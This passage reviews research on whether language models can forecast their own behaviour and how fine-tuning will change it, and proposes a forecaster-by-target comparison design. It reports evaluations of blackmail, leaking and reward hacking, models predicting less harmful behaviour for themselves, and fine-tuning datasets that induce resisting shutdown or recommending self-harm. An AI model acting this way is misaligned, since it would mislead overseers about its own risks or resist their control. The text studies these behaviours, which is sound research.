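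The researchers excluded any combination of model and evaluation that had a reliability below 0.5 or in which the behaviour never varied. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, for instance, never misbehaved in the test scenarios about blackmail, leaking and letting someone die, so there was no pattern to predict. This rule uses only the measured behaviour, so it cannot favour one kind of forecast over another.

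#### The cross-model mean and the model-specific share

The next control predicts a target's rates by averaging the measured rates of the other models. When the target is a frontier model, the average leaves out the version with the same weights and a different reasoning setting. This *cross-model mean* had an average correlation of +0.53 with the target's behaviour, higher than any method that involved asking a model. The correlation reached +0.89 for reward hacking, which here means choosing an answer for its points while believing it to be wrong. The mean did not predict how often targets broke company policy in a simulated airline help desk, where the correlation was −0.09.

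A self-forecast does not have to beat this average to show self-knowledge. The average is useful for working out how much there is to know about one model in particular. Let r_pool be its correlation with the target's behaviour. The *model-specific share*, the part of the reliable variation that other models' behaviour does not predict, is

1 − (r_pool / c)²

Dividing r_pool by c corrects for noise in the target's measured rates, and squaring the result turns the correlation into a share of the variation. If r_pool = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the ratio is 0.667 and its square is 0.44. The other models would then predict 44% of the reliable variation, and the remaining 56%, the model-specific share, would be particular to the target.

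The estimated share was about 0.04 for exam knowledge, because models largely do poorly on the same subjects. It was about 0.10 for reward hacking and up to about 0.97 for the airline evaluations. We therefore learn very little when a model shows no self-advantage in predicting its exam results, since little about those results was specific to that model.

The share is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could add, because models may be unable to report some of the stable differences between them. Comparison models closely related to the target would probably predict more of its behaviour and reduce the share, while noise in the comparison models' measured rates would increase it.

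The evaluations with the highest shares were not always good tests. The two airline evaluations had only seven test conditions per model, and forecasters saw only the start of a long interaction. Demographic bias also had a high share, but it had 33 conditions, so the lack of a self-advantage there is more informative.

#### The same question about AI agents in general

The most direct control changes who the question is about. The researchers showed a model the exact test questions and asked how often it would behave in a certain way, then asked the same about "capable AI agents in general". If the model has self-knowledge, its answers should be more accurate when the question is about itself.

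The average correlation was +0.24 for the question about the model itself and +0.28 for the general question. The difference is small and could be due to chance (95% confidence interval for self minus general: −0.10 to +0.03). For demographic bias, both versions scored +0.26. The following averages show how the result depends on what a forecaster knows:

| Forecast | Information | Average correlation |
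|---|---|---|
| The target about itself | A description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The target about itself | Its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| An outside analyst about the target | The same measured rates | +0.28 |
| The target about itself | The exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The target about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | +0.28 |
| The average of other models' answers about themselves | The exact test questions | +0.35 |

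More information improved the forecasts, but a model forecasting its own fine-tuning did not use the information better than other models did. Claude Sonnet 4, the outside analyst, learned more from a target model's record than the target did.

Asking models about themselves had one clear effect, which was to lower the rates they predicted in evaluations where a high rate is harmful. Models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and models shown the exact questions predicted rates 9 points lower. This bias hardly affects a correlation, because a uniform shift doesn't change a correlation, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to know how often a model will misbehave.

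#### Other models' answers

The researchers also tested whether other models' answers about themselves could replace the target's own answers as forecasts. The average of the other models' answers had a correlation of +0.35 with the target's fine-tuning results, compared with +0.24 for the target's own answers. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the target because averaging several forecasts cancels some of their individual errors.

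A fairer version compares single models. On average, a model's answers had a correlation of +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of only 0.02. Answers to the general question, which names no particular model, had a similar advantage, so the small difference is not good evidence of self-knowledge.

After the researchers statistically removed what the cross-model mean could predict, the target's answers to the exact questions still correlated at +0.12 with its behaviour (95% confidence interval +0.05 to +0.20). This could reflect self-knowledge, but the target may also have interpreted the questions well in a way that this particular group of models did not.

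The frontier models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the difference was +0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so the frontier models could still be modestly better.

#### Measuring behaviour again after fine-tuning

Most of these results come from models without special training, and Binder and colleagues had needed fine-tuning to get a clear effect. The researchers therefore fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved.

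Suppose a model gives in to users 40% of the time, and training teaches it to say "40%". If the training also reduces the rate to 25%, the answer will match the old measurement but not the model's current behaviour. Researchers can control for this by measuring the behaviour again after fine-tuning and scoring the forecasts against the new rates. Binder and colleagues had already done this in their main experiment. In *Strangers to Themselves*, this control showed that a fine-tuned model's forecasts could partly describe its behaviour before fine-tuning.

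Training the model again on the new rates might change its behaviour again. The researchers call this a fixed-point problem, because the process would have to reach a point where the model's description and its behaviour no longer diverge. Training on rates improved forecasts of rates from a description but not from the exact questions, and training on single prompts did not improve forecasts of rates.

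Two other studies suggest that drift is manageable. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain its answers to questions that contained hints while its behaviour was changing. The explanations followed its current behaviour more closely than its original behaviour as long as at least 70% of the training labels were correct for the current model. At 60% or below, the explanations matched neither behaviour.

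Karvonen and colleagues prevented most of the drift by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. The model's ordinary behaviour stayed almost the same, but its forecasts did not improve, so drift was probably not hiding a self-advantage in their experiment.

### Why the results differ

Training alone does not explain why some studies found an advantage and others did not. Binder and colleagues found one after training, as did Li and colleagues, but Karvonen and colleagues also trained their models and found none. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage without any training.

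The subject of the forecast seems to matter more. The clearest successes involve a short answer to one prompt, such as the first word of a reply or the option a model would choose without a hint. A model can come close to producing that answer in the same forward pass that makes the forecast. *Strangers to Themselves* suggests that fine-tuning can teach a model to read off such a property, while no single forward pass represents a rate across many situations. The behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues studied mostly appeared in long, free-form responses, and Binder and colleagues' models had also failed to predict long outputs.

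If this is right, it suggests that models will be poor at forecasting the results of fine-tuning, because a forward pass does not compute the effect of a proposed update. But none of these studies tested such forecasts.

An experiment on confidence gives some support to the idea that training teaches models to report information that a forward pass already contains. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. But on questions unlike the training data, confidence mostly tracked how strongly a model favoured one answer, even when that answer was wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with how strongly the model favoured one answer and 0.81 with accuracy.

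A model's own forward pass is an obvious place to find how strongly it favours an answer. But Yax and colleagues' main experiments did not include a second model trained on the same data, so they do not show that such a model would have done worse.

The amount of training data may also matter. Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair of models that Li and colleagues used when they found a 25-point gap, and say they are unsure why their own result differs. They suggest that a model must learn the target's general habits before it can benefit from any private information. Learning those habits would take little data when every question is about a hint, but much more when the questions cover all kinds of behaviour. They also suggest that the effect may be fragile, and note that Binder and colleagues had not found it for hints either.

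The choice of outside model probably also explains some of the positive results. In their central comparisons, Binder et al. and Mayne et al. used only models from other families, or models that differed from the target in size and training. When Li et al. included close relatives of the target, those models described the target's activations as well as the target did.

No single null result can settle the matter, partly because of how researchers state the hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* hypothesizes that a model can reach internal information "under appropriate elicitation", meaning with the right prompts or training. Someone who believes in privileged access can therefore always reply that a failed experiment used the wrong prompts or training. That reply is more convincing for untrained models than for the two that Karvonen and colleagues trained on almost 24,000 examples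 each.

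## How to build the comparison for training updates

The comparisons so far tested what models know about their present behaviour. To test forecasts of training updates, researchers can keep the same basic design, but they also have to fine-tune the models and measure how much each one changes. A full comparison would have four steps:

1. Choose several models that have similar general ability but behave differently.
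2. Fine-tune every model on the same datasets, and repeat each run with several random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the order of the examples and other chance elements of a run.
3. Ask every model to forecast how each dataset would change every model, including itself, and give all of them the same information.
4. Score the forecasts and put the scores in a table with one row per forecaster and one column per target.

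With five models, 20 datasets and three seeds, the second step takes 300 fine-tuning runs. The forecasts take much less compute, at 500 prompts for each behaviour of interest.

This proposed design combines published methods. *Looking Inward* compared pairs of models in both directions, choosing models with similar capabilities that behaved differently on the tasks. *Strangers to Themselves* includes tables that cover every pairing of predictor and target model. For one table, each of six models read records of all six models' measured behaviour, labelled by model name, and predicted how each model would behave in other conditions. The average correlation was +0.24 when a model read its own record and +0.25 when it read another model's. Both studies tested predictions of present behaviour.

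Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their target models and asked them to forecast the result. But the strongest outside forecasters in their benchmark, such as Opus 4.6, are not among its 17 targets, so nobody can check how well the targets would have forecast those models. A difference in forecasting skill could therefore hide a self-advantage or look like one.

### Forecasting the change

Researchers should score forecasts against the change that training causes, rather than the model's behaviour afterwards. Suppose model X picks the misaligned answer 2% of the time before training and 10% after it, while model Y goes from 20% to 21%. Training raised X's rate by 8 percentage points and Y's by only 1, but Y still ends up worse, which a forecaster could correctly predict from the starting rates alone. If researchers scored the final level, a model that could predict only its current behaviour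 could appear able to predict how its weights would update.

Subtracting the starting rate creates a smaller problem. Chen and colleagues found that, for any one failure, the models in which it increased tended to have slightly lower starting rates. They attribute this mostly to arithmetic, because a higher starting rate leaves a smaller measured gain. Measurement noise has a similar effect. If a model's true starting rate is 10% and a test gives 7%, the measured change will be three points too high, and a forecaster who sees the 7% can partly anticipate this. Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring the starting rate twice and using one measurement in the prompt and the other to calculate the change.

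A yes-or-no forecast also needs a rule for what counts as an increase. With 200 test questions and 20 answers to each, a shift of half a percentage point can be statistically significant, so Chen and colleagues also required the shift to exceed the drift from harmless fine-tuning. They gave the forecasters this rule but not the threshold, since a developer would need six training runs to work it out. The threshold differs between models, so a model might do well on yes-or-no questions about itself only because it can predict how easily it drifts. Also asking for the size of the change would help detect this.

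### Scoring a forecast

Two common scores for yes-or-no forecasts measure different things. The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between the forecast probability and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

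*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a forecaster ranks the cases. It is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher number to a randomly chosen case in which the failure increased than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not, counting ties as half. Perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Halving all of a forecaster's probabilities doesn't change its AUROC but usually changes its Brier score.

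The difference matters because *Strangers to Themselves* found that models tend to predict less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the test set that Chen and colleagues used, the failure increased in about 22% of cases. Suppose a forecaster cannot tell which cases these are, and always gives a 35% chance of an increase for other models and 22% for itself. Its AUROC is 0.5 for both, so it has no ability to pick out the cases where the failure increases. Yet its Brier score is better for itself (about 0.17) than for the others (about 0.19), because its bias in its own favour happens to offset its tendency to guess too high. Researchers should therefore report both scores, and be suspicious of a self-advantage that appears only in the Brier score.

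AUROC can also mislead when it pools very different questions. In the same benchmark, a forecaster that used only the frequency of each type of failure had a pooled AUROC of 0.713. It scored exactly 0.5 within each type, because it gave every dataset the same probability for that type. Calculating AUROC separately for each type and averaging the results would remove this advantage.

If forecasters predict the size of the change, researchers can score them by the correlation between predicted and measured changes. Researchers can also subtract the other models' average change on the same dataset from the target's change and score the forecasts against the difference. This focuses the test on the response specific to the target, but adds some noise from the other models.

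### The forecaster-by-target table

Let S(i, j) be forecaster i's score when it predicts target j, with higher scores being better. (Brier scores need a minus sign in front.) The self-forecasts lie on the table's diagonal, where i and j are the same model. For n models, the self-advantage is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of all the other cells:

self-advantage = (1/n) Σ S(i, i) − (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ S(i, j), where the second sum covers only i ≠ j

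This removes differences in forecasting skill and target difficulty as long as they add up in a simple way. Suppose each score is

S(i, j) = m + aᵢ + dⱼ + s·[i = j]

where m is a constant, aᵢ is forecaster i's skill and dⱼ is how easy target j is to predict. The bracket equals 1 for a self-forecast and 0 for a cross-forecast, so s is the true advantage of forecasting oneself. On the diagonal, every model appears once as forecaster and once as target, and the mean is m plus the average skill, the average ease and s. Among the other cells, every model appears n − 1 times in each role, and the mean is m plus the same two averages. Subtracting one from the other leaves s.

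Here is an example with two models and AUROC as the score:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Forecaster B | 0.66 | 0.62 |

A is the better forecaster for both targets. It beats B by 0.04 on target A and by 0.06 on target B, and its average score is 0.69, compared with 0.64 for B. If you only looked at target A, you would mistake this general skill for an advantage in predicting itself. The diagonal, where each model predicts itself, has a mean of 0.66 and the other two cells have a mean of 0.67, so the self-advantage is −0.01.

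With only two models, researchers can calculate only one self-advantage for the pair, so they cannot tell whether one model has self-knowledge and the other does not. With at least three, they can use the cross-forecasts alone to estimate how well each model forecasts and how easy it is to forecast, then check whether each model's self-forecast is better than those estimates imply.

The cancellation fails if skill and predictability multiply instead of adding. Suppose A has a skill of 0.8 and B has 0.6, and A's changes have a predictability of 0.9 and B's have 0.7. If each score is the forecaster's skill times the target's predictability, A scores 0.72 on itself and 0.56 on B, and B scores 0.54 on A and 0.42 on itself. The self-advantage is +0.02, although neither model's score gets a boost for forecasting itself. In general, the spurious advantage equals the covariance between skill and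 predictability, so it is positive when better forecasters are also easier targets and negative when they are harder ones. Comparing models of similar skill reduces the problem, because the covariance is small when skill hardly varies.

Gaps in the table can also spoil the cancellation. Fine-tuning is expensive, and Chen and colleagues trained only 27 of the 45 possible combinations of test model and test dataset. If A had been trained mostly on datasets with obvious effects and B mostly on subtle ones, averages over the available data would mix differences between the models with differences between the datasets. It is safest to calculate the self-advantage using only datasets on which every model was trained. Otherwise, a regression with separate terms for forecaster, target, dataset and self-forecast can use the incomplete data, but it requires more assumptions.

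Some forecasters will also refuse some questions. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Claude Sonnet 5 refused a question about its record of misuse with reasoning turned off, but answered it with reasoning turned on. Before scoring, researchers should decide whether a refusal counts as an error or as a forecast of, say, the average rate, and apply the same rule to every cell.

### The same prompt for every forecaster

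A cross-forecast is a fair control only if the outsider receives everything that the target receives. Chen and colleagues set a good example by using the same prompt template for self-forecasters and outsiders. The prompt defines the failure, gives sample test questions for it, includes 100 examples from the dataset, and explains how they choose the training settings. It also describes the target's size and general capability and gives its rates of this failure and the others before training.

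The starting rates matter most. Without them, a model might forecast its change better only because it knows how it behaves now, and earlier experiments had already tested that kind of self-knowledge. If every forecaster has the rates, any remaining advantage must come from something else. The same reasoning applies to the target's name. An outsider may have read about the target by name, and a target that does not recognize its own description cannot use what it has read about itself.

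In every cell, the forecaster should also have the same opportunity to reason before answering. The models in *Looking Inward* had to answer without written reasoning, which would have let them write out their answer and read off the property they were asked to predict. Researchers can allow written reasoning in this design because writing out its present answers to the test questions would not tell a model how fine-tuning would change them.

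Telling a model that it is the target can change its forecasts even if it learns nothing else. The template Chen and colleagues used refers to "the target model" and has no line telling a self-forecaster that it is that model. A self-forecast made this way tests whether having the target's weights helps, but it may not test how well a model can forecast when it knows the question is about itself.

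Researchers should fill in the whole table with neutral wording, then repeat the self-forecasts while telling each model that it is the target. It would also help to tell the other models, falsely, that they are the target. If the false statement changes their forecasts as much as the true one changes the self-forecasts, the effect comes from the wording.

Question wording probably affects the forecasts. When the models in *Strangers to Themselves* saw only a description of the situation, 72% of their answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about a typical AI assistant. They tended to answer the "you" question by stating a policy ("I would not") and the other question by estimating a frequency. If self-forecasts used the "you" wording and cross-forecasts did not, the comparison would reflect both this habit and any difference in knowledge.

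The same paper describes another way a forecaster can affect the answer. Six models saw exact test questions and predicted how well a named model would do on them. Reading the questions apparently led each model to work out its own answers, whichever model the prompt named. On exam questions, predictions about other models had a correlation of +0.28 with the forecaster's own results and +0.21 with the named model's results. When models predicted themselves, the correlation was +0.41, and the gap between +0.41 and +0.21 could look like self-knowledge. These figures come from data used to develop the methods. On held-out data, without the names, the self-advantage on exam questions was only 0.03.

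Researchers can look for this pattern in training updates by scoring each of A's forecasts about B twice, once against B's actual change and once against the change that the same dataset caused in A. If the forecasts fit A's own change better, A has some information about itself but does not apply it selectively. The ordinary table would still show a self-advantage in that case, and the second score would help explain it.

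### Datasets that separate the models

If every model responds to a dataset in the same way, a model can forecast its own response correctly without knowing anything about itself. For example, if one dataset made all five models deceptive and another changed none of them, any competent forecaster would tell the datasets apart. All 25 cells would have an AUROC of 1, and the self-advantage would be zero even if the models knew their own weights perfectly.

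Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that models respond differently. In their training runs, the type of failure accounted for 8% of the variation in whether a failure increased, the dataset for 33% and the model for 19%. The remaining 40% includes unusual responses by particular models to particular datasets, but also random errors in the outcomes. The share that depends on both model and dataset could therefore be much smaller than 40%, and measuring it would require repeated training runs.

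A pilot study could identify suitable datasets. Researchers would fine-tune all the models on many candidate datasets, keep those on which the models' changes differ most, and run the main study with new seeds. New seeds are needed because some datasets will seem to separate the models only by chance. If researchers selected datasets and scored forecasts on the same runs, the study would include many of these chance differences, which no forecaster can predict. The choice of datasets should depend only on the measured changes, not on how well anyone forecast them.

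### Seed noise and the best possible score

Two fine-tuning runs with the same model, data and settings can give different results. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (Luo, Wang and Tang, 2026) treats the result as a random variable because of initialization, data order and computations that do not repeat exactly. In that framework, the best forecast under squared error is the average result given the available information.

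Luo and colleagues divide the expected error of that ideal forecaster into two parts. The first would remain even if the forecaster had observed the whole training run. The second comes from having observed only some of the run or none of it, and it shrinks as the forecaster observes more. They argue that once training has settled into a stable phase, this second part can shrink no faster than a power law in the computation spent. The error of a forecast made before training starts includes both parts in full.

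This limit applies to self-forecasts as much as to cross-forecasts, because a model's weights contain no information about the order in which the training examples will arrive. Variation between seeds therefore limits how well any forecaster can score if it answers in advance. If a failure increases in 70% of seeds, the best forecast is 0.7, and the lowest expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

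The ceiling for a correlation is the square root of the reliability, as it is for noisy measurements of present behaviour. Suppose a model's expected change has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across datasets, and the results for one dataset have a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds. With one run per dataset, the reliability is 16 / (16 + 9) = 0.64 and the ceiling is 0.80. Averaging four seeds divides the noise variance by four, so the reliability becomes 16 / (16 + 2.25) = 0.88 and the ceiling 0.94.

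A self-advantage depends on the part of the change that is specific to the target, and noise affects this part more. In the example, suppose other models' expected changes account for 12.25 of the 16 units of variance. This leaves 3.75 units specific to the target, but the noise is as large as before. The ceiling for predicting the specific part is then 0.54 with one seed and 0.79 with four. A study with one run per dataset could easily miss a real self-advantage.

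Repeating the test can't replace repeating the training. Chen and colleagues simulated new answers from their trained models and found that about 2% of their yes-or-no labels would change. This suggests they collected enough answers, but the simulation keeps each trained model fixed, so it doesn't measure how many labels would change if the models were retrained with a new seed.

Seed noise matters much less for forecasts about a single gradient step. The training example is known, there is no order of examples to vary, and researchers can take the step on a copy of the model and measure the result almost exactly. This makes single-step forecasts a good place to start, although success on them may not carry over to full training runs.

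### How uncertain the self-advantage is

A benchmark can contain many forecasts but little independent evidence. Chen and colleagues tested forecasters on 426 questions, which came from five models, nine datasets and 27 model-dataset pairs. A dataset that happens to affect GPT-4.1 strongly can change the answers to up to 16 questions. If one model is unusually hard to forecast, that affects every question about it.

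Treating such results as independent makes them look too certain. When Chen and colleagues accounted for questions sharing a dataset, the p-value for one predictor, the target's starting rate, rose from 0.003 to 0.086. In a separate audit of fine-tuned models' behaviour, their error intervals became about three times as wide when they resampled whole types of failure instead of single conversations.

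Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in the self-advantage with a *bootstrap*, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data and measures how much the result varies. Each resample should draw whole datasets, with all their forecasts and seeds, and whole models, each with both its row and its column. If the same model is drawn twice, its forecasts about its own copy must still count as self-forecasts, not cross-forecasts.

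With only three or four models, a bootstrap is unreliable, and a permutation test is a useful addition. Researchers shuffle the columns of the table so that each forecaster has a randomly chosen "self", then calculate how often the mean of the shuffled diagonal is at least as high as the real one. Shuffling leaves the average score of each forecaster and each target unchanged, so additive differences in skill or difficulty cannot produce a false result.

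This test also shows why the design needs several models. Two columns have only two possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.5, however many questions the models answer. That minimum falls to about 0.04 with four models and 0.008 with five. Comparing two models can still provide strong evidence about that pair, as in *Looking Inward*, but it provides little evidence about models in general.

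### Forecasters trained for the task

Models that haven't been trained to forecast may fail to use information they have, so researchers will also want to train models to forecast. Those results belong in a separate table, because comparing a trained self-forecaster with untrained outsiders would mostly measure the effect of the training.

When model A is the target, models A and B should both train on the same examples of how datasets changed A, then forecast how new datasets will change it. Making B the target requires two more trained forecasters, one from each model, which learn from B's changes. A complete table for four models, in which each forecasts itself and the other three, therefore needs 16 trained forecasters.

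Training A to forecast its own fine-tuning also changes A's weights, from θ₀ to θ₁. The labels describe what happens when fine-tuning starts from θ₀. Gradients depend on the current weights, so the same dataset can cause a different change when fine-tuning starts from θ₁. The trained forecaster may therefore accurately predict the effects of fine-tuning from θ₀ but be wrong about the effects of fine-tuning from θ₁.

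The size of the shift in behaviour can vary between models. *Strangers to Themselves* trained four models to predict how often they would answer "yes" to groups of questions. It then measured how much more often each model endorsed a behaviour when this meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Training changed this gap by an average of 0.27 in Llama-3.3-70B, but by only 0.04 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

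Training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma-4-31B's self-forecasts and its behaviour rose by 0.41 after training. But the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Gemma's behaviour, by 0.12. That predictor doesn't use Gemma's self-forecasts, so only the remaining 0.29 could reflect better self-knowledge. For Llama, the rise was 0.22, of which 0.13 came from greater predictability. A comparison between the trained self-forecaster and an outsider is fair only if both predict the same version of the target.

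Researchers therefore have to say which checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, is the target. One option is the trained version, θ₁. They would fine-tune it on the test datasets and score both forecasters on the resulting changes. To avoid disadvantaging the outsider, they would also fine-tune θ₁ on the practice datasets and give the outsider the resulting labels, as *Looking Inward* did with present behaviour. This doubles the number of practice runs. If that is too many, both forecasters can learn from the old labels, and researchers can score them against the changes from θ₀ as well as those from θ₁. If the self-forecaster does better on the changes from θ₀, its forecasts probably reflect the labels it learned rather than its current weights.

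Researchers can also keep θ₀ as the target and put the forecasting skill in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that they can switch on and off. A uses the adapter when it forecasts, and the researchers remove it before fine-tuning A on the test datasets. The labels then stay correct, and nobody has to repeat the practice runs. The forecaster is no longer exactly the same model as the target, but it still contains all of the target's weights. A small adapter seems the better choice for a first experiment, mainly because it takes less compute.

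The difficulty of producing labels will probably determine which kinds of update researchers can study this way. *Looking Inward* used about 30,000 training examples per model, and each label required only one short answer. Full fine-tuning runs yield far fewer labels, even in a large effort. Chen and colleagues trained an outside forecaster on 3,216 examples spread over a dozen target models. A single gradient step can supply thousands of labels, because researchers can measure how it changes the probabilities of thousands of sentences.

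## How much an outsider can predict about a fine-tuning run

A self-forecast is evidence of self-knowledge only if it beats what an outsider could predict from the data, the recipe and earlier runs. How hard that is depends on what is being forecast. Language models can extrapolate a loss curve well and can often tell which of two runs a described change will hurt. They are much worse at predicting rewards and failures, and miss many of fine-tuning's side effects on behaviour.

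### Forecasting training curves

TEA LEAVES, the benchmark built by Zhao and colleagues, contains 682 runs. Research projects supplied 450 of them, split equally between pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its outputs. The other 232 came from 184 authors who had uploaded them to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The forecaster usually gets the first fifth of a run's curve as ten averages, along with the run's settings, description and code, and predicts eight later points.

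Losses and rewards have different scales, so the researchers compare each forecast with the simplest possible one, which is that the curve will stay at its last observed value. For each run they calculate the ratio

ρ = average error of the forecast / average error of repeating the last value

They then take the geometric mean of these ratios, R, and report the *skill score* S = 1 − R. A perfect forecaster scores 1, repeating the last value scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Suppose a forecaster's error is 0.05 on one run and 0.30 on another, while repeating the last value gives an error of 0.20 on both. The ratios are 0.25 and 1.5, their geometric mean is 0.61, and the skill score is 0.39. With a geometric mean, halving the error on one run exactly offsets doubling it on another.

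On loss curves, the best language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a skill of 0.66. The best curve fitter, a small neural network trained on synthetic curves, reached 0.62 without any information about the experiments, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Claude Opus 5 did better with the curve alone (0.71) than when it also had the settings, description and code (0.65). A high score on loss curves is therefore weak evidence that a model understands training, because the shape of the curve already provides most of the answer.

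Reward curves are noisier, and background knowledge helped more with them. Claude Opus 5 reached a skill of 0.43, while the best curve fitter in the main comparison reached 0.13. Without the settings, description and code, Claude's skill fell to 0.33. On the runs from Hugging Face, which often had sparse logs, Claude's skill was 0.31 and the curve fitter's was 0.07.

A model normally forecasts its own fine-tuning before training starts, when there is no loss curve to extend. Zhao and colleagues also tested forecasts with the curve completely hidden, on 100 pretraining and fine-tuning runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's error was then 1.32 times the error from taking the first fifth of the curve and repeating its last value. The model still ranked runs fairly well. On another 100 runs, the correlation between its predicted final losses and the real ones was between 0.61 and 0.82 within each source. An outsider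 can therefore have useful general knowledge before training and still get the actual numbers wrong.

Examples of similar runs improved the forecasts most. When the researchers added the complete curves of three related runs to the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves fell by 39%, while three random runs made almost no difference. The error fell by 81% when the search could also return runs from the same sweep (a set of runs that differ only in a few settings). Letting models run code and search the literature changed their skill by at most 0.11. An outsider who has seen how similar models responded to similar data is therefore much harder to beat than one who has only the recipe.

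Training can also make a small outside model a capable forecaster. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model on 918 logged runs, and it forecast loss curves about as well as Claude Opus 5. Its reward forecasts were worse than repeating the last value.

### Knowing what a change will do

Two further tests come closer to measuring whether a model can predict the effect of a proposed change. In one, the matching task, the strongest models could usually match two complete curves to the two groups of settings that had produced them.

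This knowledge did not carry over well to numerical forecasts. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol forecast each curve under each group of settings and kept the assignment that fitted better. On the same 256 pairs, this gave the right match 64% of the time when the model saw none of the curve, but only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when it saw the first fifth. The model seems to have paid less attention to the settings when it could see part of the curve. A model that knows something about its own fine-tuning might show it when choosing between two datasets but not when estimating a percentage, so a test of self-forecasts should include both kinds of question.

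For the other test, the researchers trained 72 small models themselves. In some runs, a code change froze the embeddings (the weights that turn each token into a list of numbers) from step 150 of 500. Forecasters saw only the first 100 steps, before the change could have any effect. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs where only one run had the change. Picking the run with the lower loss at step 100 was right 46% of the time.

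Freezing the embeddings always made the result worse, so a forecaster who assumed that any described change does harm would also have scored 36 out of 36. The researchers therefore trained another 72 models, with a helpful change in half of the test pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol again got all 36 right and Claude got 35. Without the descriptions, both were close to chance. This is good evidence that the models can work out the direction of an effect, but the tests covered only large effects of one mechanism in one small architecture.

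Failures were harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues matched 100 runs that eventually failed with 200 healthy ones. At 2% of the training budget before the failure, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each distinguished failing runs from healthy ones with an AUROC of 0.73. At 10% before the failure, their scores fell to 0.67 and 0.61, respectively. In a more realistic test that allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the language models caught between 22% and 36% of failures, while a simple statistical method caught 41%. The only method that caught more than half was a monitor using the same measurement that had defined 38 of the failures.

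None of this skill is likely to involve self-knowledge. The pretraining and fine-tuning runs come from open projects such as Marin, OLMoE and Open-R1, and the others come from public repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are closed models, so these runs did not train them. The two models may have read about some of the runs, but remembering a published log is not the same as having access to their own weights. Their skill therefore shows how well a model can forecast a training run when it is not the model being trained.

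Forecasting skill also depends on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.65 on fine-tuning losses, but Gemini scored −0.15 on rewards because it expected them to keep rising. The models in a forecaster-by-target table may therefore not forecast equally well, even if their general ability is similar.

### Datasets with surprising side effects

Developers usually care more about how the model will behave than about the loss. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in ways that someone reading the data would not expect. They released 6,575 of these datasets, each with about 150 prompts and answers. The datasets cover eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, recommending self-harm and talking as if it were the nineteenth century.

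In one of their search methods, a language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, and another step turns each description into training examples. The researchers fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B on the examples and measure the behaviour they want to produce. They keep the descriptions that score best, have a language model edit them slightly, and repeat. Two other methods come from research on subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that never mentions it.

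Ye and colleagues measured surprise by how badly other models predicted the side effect. In the multiple-choice version, three versions of GPT-5.6 read a dataset and each picked one of the eight behaviours. The surprise score is the fraction of models that missed the intended behaviour. In the open-ended version, Claude Opus 4.8 listed four possible side effects, a judge scored how closely each matched the real one, and the surprise score is one minus the highest score. In the multiple-choice version, all three models missed the intended behaviour for 20% of the datasets. In one of these datasets, the training examples are everyday questions with no sign of distress, yet the fine-tuned model apologises repeatedly when criticised.

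Twenty-one machine-learning researchers who passed an attention check also made predictions, using 64 datasets that ranged from predictable to surprising. They named a behaviour that the dataset caused in 63% of cases, compared with 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 50% for random guessing. The guessing figure is this high because most datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. If only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counts, the figures are 21% for the researchers, 57% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.5% for guessing.

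The 86% partly reflects knowledge of what fine-tuning usually does. When GPT-5.6 Sol did not pick the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which about two-thirds of the datasets caused. Someone who gave that answer every time would have done slightly better than the researchers. The researchers spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each dataset, so a more careful audit might find more. Larger language models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

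For a test of self-knowledge, it matters whether these side effects come from the data or from the model. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five more models from the Qwen and Llama families on every dataset, and counted an effect as transferring if the behaviour became significantly more common. By this measure, 72% of the datasets affected all five models. An outsider who has seen the effect in one model can therefore often predict it in another. But the measure covers only whether the behaviour increased, so the models could still differ a lot in how much it increased.

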